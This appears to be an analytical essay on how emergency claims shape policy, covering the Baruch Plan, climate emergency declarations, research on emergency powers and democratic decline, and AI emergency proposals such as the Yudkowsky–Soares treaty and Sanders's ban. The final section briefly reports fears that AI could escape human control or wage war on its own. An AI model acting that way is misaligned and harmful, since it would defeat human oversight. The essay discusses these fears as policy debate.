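In March 1946 the State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for international control of atomic energy. It was named after Dean Acheson, the official who commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who was then running the Tennessee Valley Authority. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas. He reasoned that inspection alone would fail, because a country making reactor fuel and a country making bombs do much the same work until late in the process. An international authority would therefore own the uranium mines and carry out all the dangerous work itself. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, everyone would know it intended to build bombs.

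Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode, the report had relied more on transparency and cooperation than on punishment. Baruch added penalties for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working.

Bernard Baruch spoke to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he begins with "a choice between the quick and the dead" and tells the members that they must elect "World Peace or World Destruction". It is hard to imagine a purer emergency claim. The plan also fits the definition of a sweeping plan, because a single body would have run an entire industry worldwide and no country could easily have left after surrendering its mines.

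Nobody could impose the American plan. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposal to ban the bomb first and keep the veto. On 1 July the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. At the end of the year the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet support. Diplomats kept negotiating until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

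Neither the Soviet nor the American government had ever been fully committed to international control of atomic energy. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises a recent article on the bomb, describes Truman as "only half persuaded". *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that radical schemes can attract broad support when people face an existentially dangerous technology, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

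The plan got remarkably far. One of the case studies in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* suggests that radical proposals become respectable when a new technology is spectacularly disruptive and people sense a rupture in international affairs. Both conditions were present in 1946, when newspapers had printed pictures of Hiroshima and the worst war in history had just ended. The scientists were making a claim about the future, but it drew much of its force from a disaster that had already occurred. A warning about AI may not have the same effect, because no superintelligence has caused a comparable disaster.

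The scientists' claim did help to produce a sweeping plan inside the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 nationalised the nuclear industry before it had developed, by allowing only the government to own fissionable material or the plants that made it. The act also made nearly all information about atomic weapons secret from the moment of discovery, although the scientists had campaigned for openness. Congress had held public hearings and could still amend the act, and in 1954 it allowed private companies to own reactors. The secrecy lasted longer. In October 1949, a committee under Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but its report was classified. Truman approved the programme three months later.

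The claim also led some listeners to conclusions that most of the scientists would have hated, because people who believe civilisation will otherwise end find it hard to accept a refusal to cooperate. In October 1946 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the scientists' own *Bulletin* for an international government with a monopoly on atomic weapons. He thought that if the Soviet Union would not join, the others should put pressure on it, even at the risk of war.

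The Soviet refusal and American half-heartedness led to an arms race. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which questions Truman's commitment, treats the bomb as an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people disagree about how dangerous a technology is while it is new, and by the time they agree, too much depends on it. The ability to refuse a plan is therefore not always good. But the Baruch Plan might have failed even if Stalin had signed it. Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be less feasible than partial measures, and contrasts such a monopoly with the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments set up in 1957.

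### Climate emergency declarations

Climate campaigners have used the word "emergency" far more often than the physicists did, usually in calm times. Darebin, a council in suburban Melbourne, made the first declaration in December 2016. *10 Years on* (MacAdams, 2026) reports that over 2,300 national, regional and local bodies followed its example. If the word alone could free governments from their usual restraints, there should be some sign of it by now.

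The British case looks at first like a success. Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019, after weeks of protest by Extinction Rebellion. By the end of June, Britain had a law requiring net-zero emissions by 2050, and MPs had announced a citizens' assembly on how to meet the target. The House of Commons approved the target without a vote after about 90 minutes of debate, which is very little for a commitment that affects every home and factory.

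Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency in 2019 was only partly responsible for Britain's net-zero target. The government had asked its official climate advisers in 2018 whether to adopt such a target, and they published their recommendation the day after Parliament's vote. Calling climate change an emergency probably made it easier to approve the target quickly. It did not reduce the powers of later governments, one of which delayed the ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035.

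Local declarations of a climate emergency mainly produced documents. More than 69 per cent of British local authorities have made one, but they have no clear legal duty to act on it, as IEMA's *Local authorities and climate action* observes. University of Exeter researchers who compared the declarations had to separate those with explicit, dated plans from the rest.

Victoria offers the best evidence that the declarations changed policy. *Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy* (2025), which used a language model to search the state's council policies, found that the declarations' influence went beyond symbolism, but that councils paid too little attention to equity. Climate Emergency Declaration's *Beyond the words* concluded from another 2025 study, of 39 Victorian councils, that declarations matter only if transformative action follows. Both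 studies looked at what councils wrote, which is easier to change than emissions. Councils that declared an emergency were also probably more likely than most to write ambitious plans anyway.

Hölscher, Smeds and colleagues (2025), in *Crisis as catalyst?*, say institutional barriers still prevent radical and swift action in cities. In New Zealand, according to the NZ Herald, Nissen and Cretney thought climate emergency declarations might leave "minimal opportunity" for new ways of acting. One person they interviewed said climate change is not like a fire, after which everyone goes back to normal. Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021), in *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?*, noticed the same mismatch in London, where councils used the language of immediate danger to describe a slow, global problem.

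None of this looks like the suspension of rights that worried Martin's critics. The campaign group The Climate Mobilization reports that some governments sought new legal powers after declaring an emergency but also widened public participation in decisions. Councils are poorly placed to take dictatorial power because they depend on national governments for money and authority, and because people can accept that a danger exists but refuse the sacrifices that would address it.

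Declaring a national emergency gives American presidents additional powers. Campaigners and several senators pressed Joe Biden to declare one over climate change, which would have let him restrict crude oil exports without asking Congress, but he never did. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump declared a national *energy* emergency, and his officials used it to speed up permits for oil, gas and coal projects. Climate campaigners had argued for years that energy policy was too urgent for normal procedure, and Trump acted on the same idea, though he disagreed with them about nearly everything else. His declaration also fits the pattern Sears described, because he argued that an unreliable energy supply endangered the nation and he needed no other country's agreement.

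### What a claim can do by itself

The physicists' campaign did make the public more receptive to a new order, as Scott said a crisis does. By 1949 some twenty American state legislatures had endorsed world government, which few politicians would have dared to support ten years earlier. Most withdrew the endorsement within a few years, once they feared the Soviet Union more than the bomb, whereas the peasants Scott described could not leave a collective farm so easily.

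The influence that planners gain by claiming an emergency may not last either. Oppenheimer helped design a world authority for atomic energy in 1946 but lost his security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

Emergency powers are a more serious matter, because someone who claims an emergency needs only an ally in office. More than 2,000 climate emergency declarations released almost no exceptional authority, while one presidential signature released a good deal. To judge whether a warning about AI threatens checks on power, it helps to look at who has the legal power to act on it. That person may have a different plan from the one who gave the warning.

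The Americans and Britons who heard these warnings kept their courts, newspapers, unions and elections, and used them to reject or reverse much of what the claimants wanted. The claims alone did not break their societies, but a government can break a society by acting on such a claim, as Soviet officials did to their own villages after the war scare of 1927 and the United States did to Iraq after Powell's speech. Within months of the invasion, American administrators had dissolved the Iraqi army and opened most of the economy to foreign ownership by decree, with no working parliament to stop them. The people who had to live under the plan were not the voters who had accepted the emergency claim. The same would have been true of Russell's proposal, even though he was speaking for humanity.

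## What declared emergencies do to courts, legislatures and rights

About nine in ten national constitutions let the government declare a state of emergency. A declaration usually shifts power from the legislature and the courts to the executive, and it often lets the executive suspend some rights. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. Researchers can count these declarations and study what happened in the countries that made them, whereas warnings like the atomic scientists' are too few and too different to compare statistically.

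### Emergencies and the decline of democracies

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney followed sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. They measured decline with data from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which asks more than 3,000 experts to rate countries. They found 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. In most, elected rulers gradually removed the limits on their own power.

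*Autocratization by Decree* reports as its main result that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59 per cent for the same period and number of countries, so the estimate depends a good deal on the design of the comparison. Even a 75 per cent increase can leave the risk small if it was small to begin with.

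The two political scientists described the earlier version in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). Their analysis accounted for other influences on democracy, such as economic development and inequality. They reported that 86 per cent of the democratic declines that coincided with an emergency ended in collapse. That figure is hard to interpret because the article doesn't give the share of other declines that ended in collapse.

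The main reason to doubt that emergencies themselves weaken democracy is that leaders who already intend to weaken it are the most likely to declare one. Researchers can adjust for a country's income, but they have no measure of its president's intentions. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party had spent years tightening its hold on the press and the judiciary before some army officers attempted a coup in July 2016. Erdoğan then declared an emergency, and his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. Emergency rule clearly sped up the decline, but Turkey might have reached the same point a few years later without it.

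Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged the problem in 2019 when they compared an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse. Their figure could also be inflated because the crisis behind a declaration, such as a rebellion, may damage a democracy by itself. V-Dem's main index of democracy could inflate it further because the index includes freedom of expression and association, so a government that bans newspapers under an emergency lowers its score at once, whether or not the ban lasts.

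Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, found that in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, emergencies over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, while those over domestic, man-made events were. Floods happen whatever a president intends, so if emergency powers did the damage by themselves, emergencies after floods should do some of it too. Motive, or the conflict behind the declaration, probably explains part of the 75 per cent. But an emergency after a flood also tends to be short and to cover one region, which would make it safer even under a president who wanted to abuse it.

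In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about one in seven, as unlawful. Political turmoil was more likely than a natural disaster to lead to an unlawful declaration, and autocratic governments broke the constitution more often than democratic ones.

*Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, a doctoral dissertation covering 147 constitutions since 1816, tries to get around the problem of motive. It uses a constitution's general level of detail to predict how strong its emergency powers are, assuming that a drafter's taste for detail has no other connection to later wars. On this test, stronger emergency powers gave leaders an incentive to stir up conflict. The assumption can be challenged, because older constitutions tend to be shorter and older democracies may differ in how readily they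 fight. If the result is right, though, emergency powers also help produce the crises that justify them, much as Mao created a crisis at Taiwan for his own purposes.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. All five were stable democracies that later declined, so, like Scott's book, the study can't show how often emergencies end badly. It is more useful for showing the order of events. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government rewrote the constitution in its first year, widened the emergency clauses early on, and from 2015 governed under overlapping emergencies over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. The study also counts emergency rhetoric as a separate way of undermining democracy, alongside formal emergency powers and decrees that work like them, but it does not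 measure how much the rhetoric contributed.

Even where the danger is real, formal emergency powers may not be the main way it harms a democracy. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law-review essay, tentatively concludes that terrorism might do more harm through the growth of a repressive state apparatus and the corrosion of ordinary politics than through emergency powers.

### Deaths in disasters

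Emergency powers might be worth some abuse if they saved enough lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether they save lives in natural disasters, using up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They counted only disasters that affected at least one inhabitant in a thousand.

They scored each constitution on six points. Three concern how easy it is to declare an emergency: who may do it, who must consent, and on what grounds. The other three concern the powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They then compared the number of people who died in a disaster with the number it affected.

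More people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no reliable difference overall, although easier declaration was associated with more deaths after earthquakes and floods. In the more serious disasters, governments with larger emergency powers also committed more abuses such as torture and political imprisonment.

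Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments use disasters for other ends. One of their results makes that hard to accept without qualification, because the pattern was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. Powers that exist only during a declared emergency can't cause deaths when none has been declared, so the wording of a constitution may instead be correlated with something else about how a country is governed.

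One possible explanation comes from earlier work by Bjornskov and Voigt, which found that countries prone to natural disasters tend to have more limited emergency powers. Such countries have also had more practice at evacuating people, so they might lose fewer lives for reasons unrelated to the constitution. In the disaster data itself, however, the two economists found almost no link between exposure and powers, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The study doesn't prove that emergency powers cause deaths, but it is better evidence against the claim that larger powers save lives, because a sizeable benefit should have appeared somewhere in 122 countries.

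### The pandemic

In the spring of 2020, 99 governments declared emergencies over Covid-19, and about as many did not. Weak democracies that were poorly prepared for a pandemic were more likely to declare an emergency than dictatorships or robust democracies. Governments were also more likely to declare one if their neighbours had.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Serbia, Thailand and Mauritius suspended their parliaments for a time, and Bangladesh and Nigeria suspended court operations. Researchers at V-Dem compared violations of democratic standards with how well countries controlled the disease and found no sign that the violations had saved lives. That comparison has limits, because governments facing worse outbreaks may react more harshly and repressive governments may hide deaths. V-Dem also judged that most democracies had acted responsibly, so the pandemic did not cause the general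 collapse of rights that some people feared in 2020.

Illegality was more common than collapse. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, the reverse of the pattern in the 853 earlier and mixed cases. Better rule of law and more permissive emergency clauses both raised the risk. Autocrats whose constitutions barely constrain them have fewer rules to break, which may explain part of this, though not the effect of permissive clauses. Governments with a good record may also have assumed nobody would suspect them of overreaching. The study does show that a frightened government may violate its own constitution even in a country with a strong legal tradition.

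### How the American system works

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee reported that the country had been in a declared emergency continuously since 1933. Under the Act, the president declares an emergency by proclamation and has to name the statutes he intends to use. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. The Act does not define an emergency.

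A declaration gives a president powers that Congress has written into other laws. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, has counted more than 120 of them. The powers include freezing bank accounts, calling up reservists, redirecting money meant for military buildings and taking control of radio stations. By 2025 more than forty emergencies were in force, most of them used as the basis for sanctions on foreigners. Renewal has become routine, as with Carter's declaration over Iran, and presidents have renewed the emergency of September 2001 every year.

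The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses, which the president couldn't veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in a deportation case that such votes were unconstitutional. Congress then amended the Act, and since 1985 presidents have been able to veto attempts to end their own emergencies. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should continue, but for more than forty years neither house voted on the question.

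Both houses of Congress finally voted to end an emergency in 2019. President Trump had declared it after Congress gave him much less money than he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, and he used it to take 3.6 billion dollars from military construction. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, because President Biden signed the resolution despite his administration's objections.

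Courts have been more willing to stop presidents, but they have tended to ask whether a statute allows what the president did rather than decide whether an emergency exists. In 1952 the Supreme Court made Truman give back the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War. In 2023 it struck down Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt, which relied on the Covid-19 emergency.

The largest recent test concerned tariffs. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and relied on the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency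 Economic Powers*, 2026). The law lets a president "regulate" imports, but the majority held that this does not include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress (the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*).

The ruling left open whether a trade deficit can be an emergency, although the United States has run one every year since 1976. It came about a year after the president began imposing the tariffs, when the government had already collected more than 130 billion dollars. Within hours the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Section 122 caps the rate at 15 per cent and the duration at 150 days unless Congress agrees to more. The Court therefore moved the president from an open-ended power to a limited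 one.

### Governors after Covid-19

American governors closed schools and businesses in 2020 under state emergency laws that legislators had mostly written for floods, fires and enemy attacks. Several states then cut back their governors' emergency powers.

In Michigan, the Republican legislature refused to extend Governor Gretchen Whitmer's state of emergency beyond April 2020. She kept using emergency powers under a 1945 law that set no time limit. In October the state supreme court struck down the law 4–3, ruling that it gave the legislature's power to the governor. The legislature repealed it the following year.

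Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in May 2021, so that a governor's emergency declaration now ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Kentucky's legislature limited many emergency orders to 30 days, overriding Governor Andy Beshear's veto. A judge blocked the change, but the state supreme court let it take effect in August 2021, during a severe wave of COVID-19 infections. Beshear then had to call legislators back to the capital, so elected representatives decided whether to keep his mask requirement in schools. They ended it, a decision people will disagree about.

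Party rivalry does not explain all of the reforms. All three states had a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature, but Ohio's Republican legislature overrode the veto of a Republican governor, Mike DeWine. Party did matter in Congress in 2019, when only 12 of the 53 Republican senators voted against Trump's border emergency. The Cato Institute complains that such reforms came only after governors had used the powers, which made the reforms more partisan than they needed to be.

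The shorter limits have not obviously stopped governors from acting quickly. When part of the Interstate 95 motorway collapsed in Philadelphia in June 2023, Governor Josh Shapiro declared an emergency to bypass the usual contracting rules. Traffic was moving again twelve days after the collapse, well within Pennsylvania's limit.

### Whether the powers come back down

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government had grown in bursts, during the two world wars, the Depression and the upheavals of the 1960s and early 1970s. After each crisis it shrank, but not to its earlier size. He called this a ratchet and thought the main cause was a change in beliefs. People get used to a measure, and those who gain from it organise to keep it.

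Higgs's book also covers the depression of the 1890s, a crisis in which the government hardly grew. President Grover Cleveland and most of the political elite thought relief was not the federal government's business. Higgs therefore agrees with Scott that a crisis needs leaders who want to use it.

The legal history behind the tariff case shows the persistence he had in mind. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce in wartime. Roosevelt used it to close the banks in peacetime in 1933, and Nixon's lawyers later relied on it to defend a tax on imports. In 1977 Congress confined the old law to wars and wrote IEEPA, with more conditions, for other emergencies. IEEPA kept the wording about regulating imports, which Trump relied on in 2025.

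The spending figures give Higgs weaker support. According to the Office of Management and Budget, federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of the economy in 1940 to about 43 per cent in 1944, fell to about 11 per cent by 1948, and then climbed again with the Cold War. In a study of Britain, France, Japan and the United States, the political scientists Karen Rasler and William Thompson (1985) found that global wars raised spending and taxes permanently, while smaller wars mostly did not. Anyone testing the ratchet with spending data has to decide which crisis caused an increase, because a new one has often begun before the effects of the last have worn off. Higgs would add that spending is a poor measure, since a power to ration or censor costs the government little.

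The evidence from constitutions fits his account better. Bjornskov and Voigt found that countries almost never drop an emergency clause once they have adopted one, and that governments that came to power in coups are especially likely to add one. But a clause does no harm if nobody invokes it, and its survival doesn't show that governments keep using it.

Some emergency powers have been fully withdrawn. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and still had them in 1950, when police demanded one from a London motorist named Clarence Willcock. He refused and lost in court, but the judges criticised the police for using a wartime law this way, and the government abolished the cards in 1952. The state reforms after Covid-19 went further, leaving governors in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Kentucky with less emergency power than they had in 2019. A strict ratchet would not allow this, but Higgs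 identified a common tendency, which a court or a legislature was able to reverse in these cases.

### The case for deference

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think the concern in this literature is misplaced. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency, and that they mostly do.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that any security policy trades some liberty for some safety, even in calm times. When a new threat appears, the best balance shifts, and a government that doesn't respond fails its citizens. Someone has to choose the new balance quickly, using secret and incomplete information. The executive has the intelligence agencies and a single person at the top. A judge hears one case at a time, often months later, and knows only what the parties can prove. A legislature has hundreds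 of members who must agree on a text. If a court wrongly blocks a detention and a bomb goes off, no later ruling can undo the harm, but a government can release people it wrongly detained.

Defenders of emergency powers argue that when officials panic, judges and legislators panic too, because they follow the same news. They say majorities also scapegoat minorities in ordinary times, and courts have a poor record of stopping it. They also reject the claim that liberties lost in a crisis are never recovered. If that were true, repeated crises would have left Americans with no liberty by now, yet Americans had far more protection for speech in 1970 than before the First World War.

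*The Executive Unbound* (2010) argues that elections, a hostile press and the need to keep their credibility restrain modern presidents more than law does. On this view, critics who point to weak courts and a passive Congress have not shown that a president can do as he likes.

The financial crisis of 2008 is one of their best examples. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected a 700-billion-dollar rescue for the banks, and American shares fell by about 7 per cent that day. Congress passed it four days later. When buying the banks' bad loans proved too slow, the Treasury bought shares in the banks directly, which a more detailed law would have prevented. But Congress had also used its two weeks to change the Treasury's first draft, which barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The final law allowed review and created new bodies to watch the spending, so Congress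 could defer to the Treasury on the method without giving up oversight.

### What the evidence settles

Posner and Vermeule are most persuasive about the first days of a crisis, where the statistics offer little evidence against them. The evidence of harm comes largely from what governments did afterwards. Erdoğan's emergency lasted two years, Orbán's overlapping emergencies lasted longer, and Trump collected his tariffs for about a year over a trade deficit that was half a century old. None of these was a response to something too urgent for a vote. But a shortage of time can also cause harm. In *Souverän ist, wer über die Zeit verfügt*, Ehs, Göztepe and Lemke compared Austria, Turkey and Germany during the pandemic and attributed the loss of democratic quality to lack of time, whatever the political system.

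Much of what courts decide in an emergency doesn't depend on secret information, which weakens the argument from knowledge. In the tariff case, the majority wrote, "We claim no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs" (quoted in Padfield, 2026, *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*). The justices didn't need such competence, because the dispute was about what a statute meant.

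When the executive knows more than the courts, deferring to it makes sense only if it tells them the truth, and it may not. In 1942 the American army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them citizens. The Supreme Court deferred to the army's judgment in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Government lawyers had not made clear to the justices that the FBI and the communications regulator disputed the army's claims about signals to enemy ships, though the lawyers knew this. A federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983 for that reason.

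Larger emergency powers did not go with fewer deaths in the disaster data, and violations of democratic standards brought no visible benefit in the pandemic. Both findings are evidence against the high value Posner and Vermeule place on the executive's speed and knowledge. But neither comparison covers terrorist plots or wars, where secrecy matters more, and Posner and Vermeule were writing about the United States, not 122 countries. Rich democracies have faced too few sudden attacks to settle the question for those cases.

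The main doubt about Lührmann and Rooney's finding is that emergency declarations may not cause democratic decline, because would-be autocrats may be the likeliest to declare emergencies. That doubt is a weaker argument for judicial deference than it first appears. A judge has to decide how far to trust the leader who has just declared an emergency. If would-be autocrats are the likeliest to do so, the declaration is a reason for more scrutiny even if it causes no decline. Peltz's results suggest that scrutiny works, since abuse was less likely where there was an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate.

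Legislatures can also act faster than Posner and Vermeule suggest. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members climbed the fences while staff blocked the doors with furniture. Within three hours, 190 members had voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn. Large crowds outside and soldiers who hesitated to use force helped them. If the troops had arrived sooner or obeyed more readily, the vote might never have taken place.

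## Emergency claims about AI and the plans they support

South Korea's legislators could vote down martial law because President Yoon's decree had definite contents. An emergency claim about AI gives people less to vote on, because a speaker can attach almost any plan to it. Sanders's speech of 2 December shows how loosely the claim and the plan are connected. According to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026), his prepared remarks drew on warnings from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. All three lead efforts to build more capable AI, and Sanders used their warnings to argue for outlawing what those efforts may produce.

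### The reasoning in its general form

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, set out the reasoning behind many such claims in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white or grey, meaning that the inventions did good or a mixture of good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. To show that humanity may have avoided one only by luck, he imagined that physicists in the 1930s had found a way for anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A few people among billions would have used it, and no government could have erased the knowledge.

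Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no authority can make the great powers cooperate, and some people are willing to do terrible things. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a halving of global output for more than a decade.

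If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, protection against the worst technologies would require much stronger preventive policing, much stronger global governance, or both. Bostrom illustrated the policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones, which he gave the Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software screens the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious.

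Bostrom did not propose building the panopticon, though readers sometimes think he did. He claimed only that nobody could reasonably be confident his hypothesis was false, not that it was true. He also held that if it were true, people would have a reason to want surveillance and world government, but that this would not settle whether to have them, because both could make tyranny more likely. Even a surveillance system that a government built and left switched off would be dangerous, since somebody might switch it on. He did endorse trying to slow the most dangerous technologies relative to protective ones.

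Bostrom set no deadline, so he was not making an emergency claim. People who make one about AI add that AI is the black ball and that somebody is about to draw it. Bostrom's argument requires only that some authority be strong enough to restrain everyone else. That authority could be a world agency, a single victorious country or a president with emergency powers, and people who warn about AI have proposed all three.

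### Plans to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and Nate Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody on Earth, and that humanity would get no second try. They decline to predict when this will happen. Since they think nobody can tell which step will be the last safe one, they want work toward superintelligence to stop now.

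They propose a treaty under which governments would move the most advanced AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. They suggest, for example, that nobody should have more than eight of the best chips of 2024, which fit in one server, without monitoring. Governments would also ban publishing research on more powerful or efficient AI methods. If a country kept building a forbidden data centre after warnings, the others would sabotage it or, as a last resort, bomb it, even if that country had nuclear weapons.

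A democracy would have to join the treaty by its usual procedure, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The people of a country that refused to join would have no such protection, as under Russell's 1946 proposal. Yudkowsky has answered complaints about the proposed bombing by saying that he means lawful, predictable force by states, never violence by individuals. The ban on publishing gets less attention than the bombing but may matter as much, because it would make it harder for outside scientists to show that the danger had passed or that the treaty was failing.

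MIRI has also described a more limited step, an "off switch" for halting AI development. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) noticed that MIRI repeatedly returns to this idea in a statement it published in 2025. Governments could build the switch now and decide later whether to use it. That would leave more of the decision to future voters, though it carries the risk Bostrom saw in any system that somebody might one day switch on.

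The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026, would pause advanced AI and permanently outlaw superintelligence. It contains no provision for bombing other countries. Sanders named several threats in his speech, including lost jobs and damage to democracy, but the greatest was that AI could escape human control and "threaten the very existence of humanity". He asked for "immediate and bold action" and admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but added, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

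Sanders argues that a needless ban would do less harm than a fatal mistake. He doesn't claim to know that superintelligence would kill people, which puts him far from the certainty that Scott feared in planners.

He also asked for no emergency power. Gioino reports that his bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. He plans to bring it back in January, when the Democrats take control of both chambers. Even then, its supporters would normally need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. The ban would be sweeping in scope, but a later Congress could repeal it like any other law, despite the word "permanently".

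### Plans to build first

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI before writing *Situational Awareness*. He feared that China's government would reach superintelligence first, by theft if necessary, and gain an overwhelming military advantage. He thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that superintelligence could follow soon afterwards. He expected the American government to take charge by 2027 or 2028 through what he called "the Project".

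In his account, the leading companies would join the Project more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide enormous sums. The country would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He also urged the government to loosen the permitting rules that delay new power plants.

Elections, courts and Congress would survive under Aschenbrenner's plan, and he argued that American checks and balances would restrain superintelligence more safely than a start-up's board. But he had the Manhattan Project in mind as a model, and similar secrecy would leave most legislators as uninformed as Senator Truman was in 1943.

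President Trump made the same comparison openly in November 2025, in an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and said America was in a race for global technology dominance. He directed the Department of Energy to join its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one platform for AI-assisted research, and gave the energy secretary 270 days to show it working on at least one scientific problem.

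That is a short deadline, but the order gave the president no new power. He was instructing his own departments, they could spend only what Congress appropriated, and a later president could revoke the order. The Genesis Mission also concerns scientific research in general and does not aim at superintelligence. It has the Manhattan Project's urgency without its secrecy or hidden budget.

### A plan to take control

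*The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* is the one plan here that relies on emergency power. The New Republic published it in 2023, soon after Musk and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause. The article warned of "godlike" AI under private control that could one day wage war on its own, and it cited a figure from The Economist of a 5 per cent chance that AI would exterminate humanity. It argued that for AI "it is already 1939": such AI might be years away, but so was the atomic bomb then.

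The New Republic objected that the open letter's signatories had appealed to companies, which would never stop because of the profit motive, whereas Einstein had written to a president. The magazine therefore called on the president to declare a national emergency and put government-paid directors on the boards of OpenAI, DeepMind and their competitors. The directors would have no vote, but they could read every internal document about AI development and would have "some say" in keeping the work consistent with national security. Their reports would help the president decide when to order a pause.

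The plan has limits. The companies would stay in private hands, and the president would send the directors' reports to Congress. The order would expire after a year unless the directors the president had appointed and his own defence secretary decided to renew it. Congress could override it at any time, but in practice that would probably take two-thirds of each house, as with Trump's border emergency.

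The Supreme Court's 1952 steel-mill ruling is another obstacle. The magazine answered that steel posed no threat to the state and that the directors would collect information without taking property. But the Court objected mainly because Truman had acted without authority from Congress, and calling the plan information collection does not give it that authority.

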